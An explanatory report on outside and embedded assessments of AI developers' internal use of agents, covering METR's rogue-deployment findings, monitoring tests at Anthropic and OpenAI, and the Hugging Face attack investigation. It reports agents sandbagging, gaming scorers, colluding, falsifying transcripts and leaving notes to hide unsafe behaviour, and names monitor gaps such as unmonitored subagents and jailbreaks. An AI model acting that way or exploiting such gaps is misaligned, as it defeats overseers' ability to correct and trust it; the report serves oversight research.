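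It is becoming more plausible that a model could recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning. UK AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. It warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

A model that recognises a test can also behave worse than it would in real use. In the UK simulation, Astra may have attacked more often because it thought nobody could get hurt. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness just by assuming that real behaviour is worse.

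A related danger is that a model may deliberately underperform on tests. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring, but its reasoning showed signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those samples. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

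OpenAI's main response is to make tests resemble real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents, replayed each up to a certain point, and let Astra continue in a simulated workspace. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, far less than in Apollo's tests but more than Sol's 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded the runs in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is the card's best evidence that Astra behaves better in ordinary work, although the monitor relied largely on the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reveals less than Sol's.

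Specialists disagree about how useful such tests still are. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. A LessWrong essay, *GPT-6 Astra*, argues that OpenAI draws unjustified conclusions from its alignment tests and treats some possible warning signs as good news. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is more positive. He told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat to pursue long-term goals beyond the task at hand, though he also thinks test results are hard to apply outside the test settings.

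### Beyond the interface

Outsiders could not have replayed staff's real tasks or tested internal monitoring through an ordinary interface, because both require the company's records and working environment. In one monitoring test, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on programming tasks without getting caught, and the first layer of the company's monitoring flagged only 2.1% of the runs. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly.

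Tests like these require access to the developer's staff and systems, which a few outside assessors have had. Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular could not have run them even with more days on the same interface.

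## What have outside assessments of internal AI use found?

METR conducted the broadest assessment of this kind from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI agents in their own work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, focuses on the danger of a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

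METR did not say whether Mythos Preview was among the models it examined, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Anthropic's staff began using the model about a week into the assessment window.

### Why METR assessed companies

An agent's chances of misbehaving without being caught depend partly on the company using it. The same model could be fairly harmless at a company that gives it few permissions and watches it closely, and much more dangerous at one that does neither. A test of the model alone doesn't account for these differences, and a test tied to a release doesn't cover what happens between releases, when a company may give its agents new tools and permissions.

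METR therefore designed an assessment of each company that it could repeat at intervals, regardless of what the companies were releasing. It first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, as Delaney and colleagues do for internal risk. Means are the harmful actions an agent can take, motive is whether it might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

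### Able engineers, poor conspirators

METR assessed the agents' capabilities using four of its own benchmarks, two outside benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and the companies' accounts of what agents did for them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents could finish projects that would take human experts days or weeks when they could easily check their progress, as in rewriting an existing program or searching for software flaws. They did much worse at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

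The best models completed almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that take a professional 10 or 20 hours. But when Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access and told to make as much money as possible, it earned nothing in any of four runs, according to 80,000 Hours. Agents do well when they can make many small attempts and quickly learn which ones worked. Anyone hiding from an investigation can't work this way, because the first clear feedback may be getting caught.

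The evidence on motive came mostly from cases where models cheated. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to game the scoring in about 80% of attempts. This rate does not apply to everyday work. Companies report much less cheating in their own documents, and 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to task difficulty, since cheating is this common only when a task is extremely hard or impossible.

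Cheating is relevant to rogue deployments because an agent usually has limited computing power for its task, and obtaining more is one way to finish. In one case, Opus 4.6 was instructed to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that turned out to have no credit left. It reasoned that the scorer would check only the output, then found a free model online to use instead. This was far from a rogue deployment, but an agent could start one for the same reason, to finish its task.

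METR also collected incidents from public documents, the companies' private reports to it and its own tests, giving little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The motive of finishing a task, or appearing to, could explain why an agent would start a small rogue deployment, but it is a weaker reason to keep one going after the task is over.

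### Could the companies have caught them?

METR's conclusion depended heavily on the models' chain of thought. METR found that the most advanced models had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so a monitor that read the reasoning would probably work. Details from the companies about how they built their models supported this finding, because they ruled out long step-by-step reasoning without a chain of thought. The companies also told METR that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable. Such training might have made it misleading. The companies' monitors had caught many real cases of misbehaviour, but varied in quality.

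METR's David Rein had also tested Anthropic's monitors during his three weeks at the company by playing a model that wanted to evade them. He succeeded with modest effort, but he could plan in private. METR judged that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming. Because a model has to plan in text that monitors can read, METR concluded that evasion would be very hard for current models.

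The models were also bad at choosing a plan. Rein compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past the monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models could tell them apart only about as well as chance. With only 32 strategies, a model that gets half right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Still, a model that could reliably recognise a good strategy would probably have done better.

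Rein did not think the monitoring was likely to catch a badly misaligned model in any particular act. He expected it to catch the model within days, or at most weeks, because achieving anything significant would take many acts. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose that each suspicious act has only a 2% chance of detection, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* acts unnoticed is then

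0.98^*n*

which is 82% for ten acts, 13% for a hundred and less than 2% for two hundred. The 2% is invented, and the assumption of independence is important. An agent that found one method that worked every time could carry on indefinitely, which is why the models' poor choice of strategy was so reassuring.

METR concluded that internal agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

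Written reasoning now provides less reassurance than it did in March. UK AISI's tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra can solve considerably harder problems than its predecessor without writing any reasoning. An assessment that relied on written reasoning in March would need new evidence to reach the same conclusion about Astra.

### What the companies controlled

The participants had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after reading their comments. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but when METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, as they had for GPT-5.

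The companies kept control in other ways. Each could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so we know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether others dropped out. Each could also remove or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR promised to mention such removals only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admitted was a subjective decision. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

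METR's work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it said this affected the pilot's design and decisions made along the way. It was slow to challenge redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it thought were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It still stood by its conclusions. A reader commented below the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

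That comment is fair, but the pressure does not affect every finding equally. An evaluator who wants to stay on good terms with a company has reason to soften criticism but not to invent it. METR's conclusion that agents could start a rogue deployment at these companies went against that pressure, so in this respect it deserves more trust than the more comforting conclusion that the deployment would not last. Readers most need to see the evidence for the comforting conclusion, and companies have the least reason to hide that evidence.

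### Three visits

Evaluators worked inside a company in three smaller exercises during 2026. The working times in the table are upper limits, calculated as if everyone had worked full days throughout.

| | Anthropic's monitoring | Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One from METR | Two from METR, one from Redwood Research | One from METR, one from Redwood Research |
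| Time on site | Three weeks | Six days between 29 July and 16 August | 21 July to 11 August |
| Working time, at most | 15 person-days | 18 person-days | 32 person-days |
| First public account | 26 March | 26 August | 22 October |

**Anthropic's monitoring.** An Anthropic employee proposed Rein's visit, separately from the Frontier Risk Report. Rein had access to internal systems but examined only some of those that monitor and secure the company's agents. The public account left out sensitive information, and some of his findings first appeared in METR's report in May. Charnock and colleagues describe the visit as the first embedded assessment of an AI developer.

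On 29 July, OpenAI and the evaluators agreed to investigate seven questions about the agents that had attacked Hugging Face: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark itself had contributed. OpenAI added the last question. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the answers and discusses their limits at some length.

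The evaluators did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to fix the problems. These topics were all outside the agreement. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later.

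The visit was supposed to last two days. The evaluators began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They raised questions about how OpenAI had put this set together, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit they received a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. In all, they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR says the return visits led it to expand and revise the report significantly.

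Two limits were harder to overcome. The evaluators could not run the internal model that did most of the damage because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, far too much for the evaluators to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. METR warns that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. The main model the evaluators used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. The attackers had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

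The evaluators still found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. This doesn't contradict METR's conclusion in May, because OpenAI had started these agents itself and Hugging Face cut off their access within days. But coordination on this scale, four months after the assessment window closed, fits METR's warning that its findings would soon go out of date.

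OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the evaluators paraphrased others. METR could tell readers whether the redactions mattered, and said that nothing else important to its conclusions was missing. METR took no payment apart from the credits. It admitted that, while writing the report, it worried a harsh one might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents.

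On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, METR began a separate assessment of the company's internal monitoring. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, it was meant to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether agents could in principle get around the monitoring. The two evaluators could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

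Such precautions address a real risk. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

The evaluators estimated that the monitoring system could cover about 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. This is an upper limit on what the monitors could catch, since a monitor can examine an action and still miss the problem. The estimate describes the system on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system during the visit.

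OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary ten weeks after the visit ended. CNA reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. These terms were stricter than those for the Hugging Face investigation, which the same organisations had carried out at OpenAI that summer. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

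Both reviews of monitoring found weaknesses. Anthropic was fixing its weaknesses as they were discovered. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

### Small teams and willing companies

These exercises show that outside assessments are feasible, at least when companies want to cooperate. Four rival companies let the same outside group use their internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI gave evaluators access while its own investigation was still under way, and provided more data when they asked. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any secrets leaked as a result.

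There is also good evidence that working inside a company reveals things that an interface does not. METR called one of the flaws at Anthropic "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, according to Charnock and colleagues. At OpenAI, the evaluators got the larger set of transcripts by talking to the people who had built the first one. The pilots don't show how much of this value came from the evaluators being outsiders. Neither company had its own staff carry out the same review for comparison, and three weeks of determined attack by employees might have found many of the same flaws. The stronger case for outsiders is that they can tell the public what they found, but the terms restricted this most.

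The three visits were carried out by very small teams and together took at most 65 person-days, about three months' work for one person. A small team can prove that a weakness exists by finding it, but when it finds nothing in some part of a system, it may only have run out of time. Charnock and colleagues consider the first two visits feasible and valuable, but note that they were short and covered a narrow range of internal activity.

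The results also can't be extended to developers that didn't take part, such as xAI, because all four companies volunteered, and a company with poor safeguards has more reason to refuse. The evidence on the four was uneven too. When METR published its report in May, it had tested the monitoring from the inside only at Anthropic, and it has since helped to do so at OpenAI. For Google and Meta, it had to judge opportunity largely from what the companies told it. The most detailed findings of weakness concern Anthropic and OpenAI because they let evaluators in, and this doesn't show that their monitoring was worse than anyone else's.

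METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company assessment in late 2026, but it is unclear whether the repeat has begun. METR's list of updates shows no second report up to 5 November, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the first. Some related work has gone ahead. OpenAI updated its answers to the main claims in the questionnaire for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR investigated the pace of research inside Anthropic from August to October, and on 5 November it published a review of the automated research part of Anthropic's August risk report. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Each of these involves only OpenAI or only Anthropic, so none would update METR's findings on Google or Meta.

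## How does an embedded assessment work?

The three visits in 2026 had different terms for time, access and publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Charnock and colleagues published on 21 September 2026, proposes a common design. Evaluators would get the same access as a developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and both sides would settle seven questions before work began.

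### Seven questions to settle first

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three at a minimum, with other areas to follow |
| Information: how may they gather it? | From systems, staff and documents | From all three, with access by default |
| Duration: how long do they stay? | A fixed period; a flexible one; continuously | Continuously, with flexible reviews until that is feasible |
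| Timing: when do they come? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after set events; unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes; where nobody is there continuously, scheduled visits as well |
| Terms: what does the contract cover? | Access; security; independence; legal protection | All four, agreed in advance |
| Disclosure: what does the public get? | Nothing; a statement that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
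| Escalation: who hears of serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; the government | The senior employee, then the board; the government as a later extension |

Recent incidents exposed gaps in monitoring and containment, and METR's pilot at Anthropic found more. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so changing one setting hid an agent from it. A bug also left subagents, the helpers that an agent starts, unmonitored. Simple jailbreaks got past the monitors even on traffic they covered. METR's account mentions no test of what happened after a monitor raised an alarm, the step that failed at OpenAI in June and September. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to follow each alarm through to the people who have to act on it.

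Evaluators have less experience with the other two areas, security controls and alignment. As far as Charnock and colleagues know, nobody has run an embedded assessment of security controls, and companies may not want to show an outsider exactly how their sandboxes work. For alignment, evaluators would test checkpoints and also judge whether today's training methods will still work on the models of three, six and twelve months from now. This second task is closer to forecasting than testing, and it relies partly on interviews with the people whose methods are being judged.

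Evaluators need access to systems, staff and documents because each can expose errors in the others. A document may report a high detection rate, a direct test may show that the rate came from weak attacks, and an engineer may know which part of the system nobody attacked. All three kinds of access carry risks. Attacking live monitors can set off false alarms. Staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators can't see. Companies also worry that courts could demand documents once an outsider has them. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its security consultant's report on a data breach.

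A visit with a fixed end date is easy to staff, but it ends even if the evaluators have just found something. A flexible end date avoids this but requires a rule for when to stop. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because developers change their models, tools and monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. Evaluators who stay for a long time may grow too close to their hosts, so off-site colleagues should periodically review their findings.

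If the developer alone chooses when visits happen, it may pick times when it expects good results. A fixed schedule prevents that but gives the developer time to prepare. Unannounced visits are the most likely to show normal conditions, but they are hard to combine with vetting, managed laptops and escorts. Evaluators who already have desks in the building largely avoid this trade-off.

The contract should require the developer to give evaluators anything relevant they ask for, unless it has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is. In return, evaluators would accept company laptops, activity logs and limits on what they take away. They also need a "safe harbour", a promise that the developer won't sue them for good-faith testing within the agreed scope, and rules on conflicts of interest.

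### Who edits the report?

In this design, evaluators have the final say over their report. The developer sees a draft, can point out errors, and has a narrow right to redact. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed similar limits. As Charnock and colleagues describe them, a developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.

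"Commercially sensitive" is a broad category, since almost everything about how a leading developer trains its models has commercial value. When METR reported on the pace of Anthropic's research, Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative, and this rule would probably allow those cuts. So the rule protects evaluators' conclusions much better than the evidence for them. Evaluators would also state whether the redactions matter to their conclusions. Readers would have to trust that statement, though a second evaluator or a government body could check it by reading the full version. Charnock and colleagues suggest sending the government a largely unredacted report only in particularly serious cases.

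The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block publication, though the public would still learn that a review had taken place, and when. The clause might persuade hesitant companies to take part, but it would also let them suppress the worst findings. The paper instead recommends a guarantee that developers cannot block publication.

### Testing a stated claim

Apollo Research argues that developers should have third parties assess training runs or verify the developers' own safety claims. In a claim-based assessment, the developer states something specific about its models, and the evaluator looks for evidence that would confirm or refute it. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI uses four claims, which thezvi reports. In substance, they are:

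- Training gave the models no incentive for subversion.
- Even demanding tests and deliberate attacks fail to provoke it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- If a model reasoned its way to subversion, that reasoning could be detected.

The two sides have to agree on three definitions before the evaluators look at any data, because the claim about internal use depends on them. "Models" could mean every model inside the company or only the ones both sides agreed on. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the pilot covers specific models and periods. "Internal use" may or may not include evaluations, during which the attack on Hugging Face began. "Subversion" may require an aim of working against the developer, or may include getting around a safeguard just to finish a task. In July, OpenAI's agents took control of parts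 of the company's own research infrastructure, so under the broadest definitions the claim was false before anyone began to assess it, though under the narrowest it could still hold despite every incident described so far.

The evaluators need transcripts of the agents' work, including the raw reasoning. Because transcripts can be incomplete or falsified, the evaluators also need records that the agents could not have written themselves, such as logs of network traffic and of the use of computing power, passwords and keys. METR and Redwood estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, because environments had reset or runs had ended early. Agents had also falsified parts of other transcripts.

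The evaluators should read every serious alarm and find out what staff did about it. They should look especially closely at agents with powerful permissions and any work the monitors don't cover. Even a small gap in monitoring can matter a lot. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack.

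For everything else, they need a random sample. Suppose they examine *n* sessions, find no attempt, and would recognise an attempt with probability *d*. They can then be 95% confident that the true rate of attempts is below about

3 / (*n* × *d*)

If agents ran a million sessions and the evaluators examined 10,000 without finding an attempt, up to about 300 attempts could still have happened, even if the evaluators would recognise every attempt they saw. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that monitors caught 80% of cases on average when they had access to an agent's reasoning, and 52% when they didn't. At those rates, the limit rises to about 375 and 577. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform and hide it, OpenAI's monitor caught fewer than 11% of cases. At 11%, the limit would be more than 2,700. That was an artificial test of a different kind of behaviour, so the figure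 only illustrates how much the limit depends on *d*, the share of attempts the evaluators would recognise.

Interviews can uncover information missing from the logs. Evaluators could ask the staff who handle alarms which ones they dismissed and why, and ask engineers which runs they stopped early. They could also ask people who work with agents every day about odd behaviour they never reported. It matters who chooses the interviewees. At OpenAI, the company chooses them, although Apollo can suggest names.

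Evaluators can only infer an agent's motives and anything it considered without writing down. An agent that disables a check, for example, may want to escape oversight or may only want to finish its task. A clean record may mean that the model never had a good opportunity to misbehave, or that it knew it was being watched. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its models may understand their monitoring better than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

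A single clear case would refute the claim, but no sample can prove it. An evaluator could say at most that a search of a certain size and detection rate found no attempts at subversion. The detection rate comes from work on Apollo's fourth claim, that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. If that claim fails, a search that finds no attempts would provide very little evidence about internal use.

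Evaluators also need a verdict between "true" and "false", because they may agree with a claim but find the support for it inadequate. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research, it agreed with the conclusion but did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported it.

### Starting from the risk

METR uses a third design, which starts with a danger and looks for anything relevant to it. METR (2025) set a goal of regularly assessing whether the AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control. Its October 2026 proposal for alignment assessments takes a similar approach to model behaviour. OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, says the proposal is for "a broad survey of misalignment" but that METR's first alignment assessment at the company will be narrower. To investigate incidents, METR proposes reading transcripts,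 interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Evaluators would respond to the same event differently under each of the three designs. According to a UA.News report on OpenAI's findings, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes during training with instructions for later versions of itself to hide its mistakes or unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator following Charnock and colleagues would ask whether the monitors covered those notes and whether anyone acted on the alarms. Apollo would ask whether the notes refute the claim that training did not incentivise subversion. METR would search for related behaviour elsewhere and try to find out which part of the training had rewarded it.

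Checking agreed claims makes an assessment precise and lets both sides know when it is finished, but the evaluator may miss problems the claims don't cover. A survey can find problems nobody thought to ask about, but it has no natural end, and a clean result is harder to interpret. An assessment could sensibly begin with a survey and use the results to choose the claims. If the developer writes the claims alone, it also decides what the assessment will overlook.

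### When should testing start?

An embedded assessment can be useful as early as training. Apollo Research calls an assessment at this stage a training-run assessment. It can cover checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, the model's attempts at those tasks, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo's main reason for assessing during training is that testing the final checkpoint will not be enough to detect scheming. A model might begin to scheme partway through training, then learn to leave the reasoning unstated or phrase it innocently, so that the finished model would show no obvious signs of scheming.

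Charnock and colleagues cite some evidence that relevant behaviour changes during training. As OpenAI trained its o3 model for greater capability, the share of cases in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. At Anthropic, a technical error let a model's private reasoning affect its reward in 8% of training episodes, and this may teach a model to write reasoning that its trainers like. Someone who saw only the finished model could easily miss both cases, though neither shows a model scheming.

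Early testing does not have to delay a release, because evaluators can examine one checkpoint while training continues on the next. But it does expose valuable trade secrets. To limit this, Apollo suggests that evaluators look at samples of the training environments, since a few examples would not help a competitor much.

A model is convenient to review before wide internal use because it is complete enough to test but few people depend on it, so holding it back causes relatively little disruption. Anthropic and OpenAI both conduct such reviews themselves, and did so for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra respectively, though Anthropic's single-day review proved too short. Outsiders have a smaller role at this stage. According to the companies, outside testers finished testing Grok 4 before xAI's staff used it widely, but finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI's staff were already using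 it widely.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed writing safety cases for training, which would move the decision earlier than a review before internal use. A useful case would have to include the reasons a run is safe to start or continue, the assumptions behind them, and the observations that would overturn the argument. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company already tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and considers them when deciding whether to continue or change a run. Outsiders could compare a written case with what the company then did. But the case could become a formality if the same team wrote it, judged it and ran the training.

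Continuous assessment can catch problems that emerge only when thousands of agents do real work, or when staff give an old model new tools, though it may find them after they have caused damage. UK AISI has suggested testing whenever a model passes the previous best results during training or deployment, whenever a developer makes significant changes to a system already in use, and whenever outside advances let users get more out of it. On-site evaluators are well placed to notice the first two.

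Testing just before release comes too late to address risks from internal use, but it is the best way to check the filters and settings that customers will get. If evaluators are scarce, it seems best for them to review a model before it is widely used inside the company and then assess it continuously. The pre-release test could then focus on what the developer changed for customers.

### Who can stop a model?

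Most assessments so far have ended in advice to management, which is quick and needs no new rules. Anthropic fixed the bug that left subagents unmonitored less than 24 hours after METR found it. But the fix was easy and everyone wanted it, and METR's public report describes no procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused. Advice is weakest when following it would mean stopping an expensive training run. Charnock and colleagues would make a senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, formally accountable for the response. That makes it harder for a team to ignore criticism of its own work, though the accountable employee still works for the company.

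A board can overrule management, so Charnock and colleagues would send it serious or unresolved concerns. They also mention OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversee safety at the two companies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reads Anthropic's policy as giving several of its leaders and oversight bodies, including the board and the Trust, a chance to veto big advances in capability. Thezvi regards the policy as a plan because the company can change it at any time. A board may also be slow, lack technical knowledge, or share management's interest in keeping up with rivals. Someone also has to define which findings are serious enough to send to the board, a question Charnock and colleagues leave open.

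Notifying a government takes the decision outside the company. Officials may be able to investigate and demand changes, and they don't lose revenue when a model is late. But companies may refuse to admit evaluators who can report to the authorities. Notice also achieves little if the officials who receive it can't act. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress seems to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a model. Amodei disputed parts of Calvin's wider criticism in a long reply.

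None of the options in the paper by Charnock and colleagues lets the evaluator stop a model. The case for a binding veto is that every other route relies on someone else to act. In June, OpenAI's own staff received an alert and let the evaluation continue. An evaluator with a veto could have halted it without having to persuade anyone first.

The case against giving evaluators a veto is that current tests are too unreliable to justify one. A small private group accountable to nobody could mistakenly hold up a valuable model for months. Companies would have a strong incentive to show such evaluators as little as possible. Evaluators might also hesitate to report a doubtful finding if doing so would stop the company's work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement a company's safety processes and governance but do not replace them.

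These objections are strong when the finding is a judgement about a model's alignment, but much weaker when it concerns a simple condition that anyone can check, such as whether a supposedly isolated test environment can reach the internet. A veto limited to such conditions would have been useful at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and would not require agreement on how to measure alignment. For other serious findings, a reasonable minimum is that the board must respond in writing by a set date, and that the government is told if the board does nothing.

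### Access and evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection to embedded assessments. Evaluators may have a desk, a laptop and permission to see everything, but still learn little.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He expects a team of six with employee-level access to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the volume of documents. In his experience, two auditors find real problems in the areas they reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

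Krell is right about what happens when auditors look wherever they have time, but auditors who sample at random can calculate their error, as in the example of the 10,000 sessions. A small team that publishes how it chose its sample can support a modest claim about a large system, though not a general statement that the company is safe.

The other reason is that nobody knows how to measure alignment well, even with full access. Anthropic has complete access to its own models, yet its automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking model that was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Redwood Research argues that alignment assessments are less reliable than developers claim, and points out that Anthropic was only "moderately confident" that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would add to the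 risk. Anka Reuel, who co-wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, told NPR that evaluation is "a mess" and that it brings in more sources of variation as it widens from a model to a system to many agents.

The evidence still has some value. OpenAI found that models prone to reasoning about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests had misjudged how often models would misbehave, but models that did better in them still tended to do better in practice. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that evaluation awareness makes it necessary to give outsiders deeper access, including to a model's internals. The objection matters much more for some of the three areas of an embedded assessment than for others. Assessors with access can check in an afternoon whether a monitor covers subagents, but even developers, who have full access, have not established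 whether a model would turn against them.

Supporters often compare embedded evaluators with inspectors in nuclear power and banking, two industries that accept inspectors despite having trade secrets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps a continuous presence at those with assets over $500 billion. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms and have read-only access to a bank's systems. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. AI companies could copy these arrangements almost unchanged.

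In other ways, embedded AI evaluators compare poorly with resident inspectors. Resident inspectors work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas an embedded evaluator is there at the company's invitation, under a contract. Krell adds that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff, and a process that has been examined for decades. Nuclear inspectors also check a plant against established technical requirements, and its design changes slowly. AI evaluators have no comparable standard for alignment, and the system they study may have changed by the time they publish.

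International nuclear safeguards are a closer match. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors may visit only agreed points within the sites a country has declared, the country can have its own people accompany them, and each inspector needs the country's approval, partly to protect industrial secrets. Even with these restrictions, inspection has become standard practice, and some visits are unannounced. But inspectors who see only declared sites can miss an undeclared one. Embedded evaluators who may examine only agreed models face the same problem, unless they can also see the records of computing power that would reveal another large model in training.

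## What access have companies promised and granted?

Nine days before Charnock and colleagues published their design for embedded assessments, Anthropic's chief executive committed his company to something very similar. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive said OpenAI would follow. By mid-November 2026, both companies had signed agreements with outside evaluators, on quite different terms.

### The September pledges

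On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment. They would examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei said Anthropic would do this whether or not its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of the others. He was calling for companies to slow down, and his reason for proposing the access was that nobody could verify a slowdown without outsiders working inside the companies.

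He described the access as "permanent" and "employee-level" in a social media post that day, according to The Guardian's *We must slow the pace*. He also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control".

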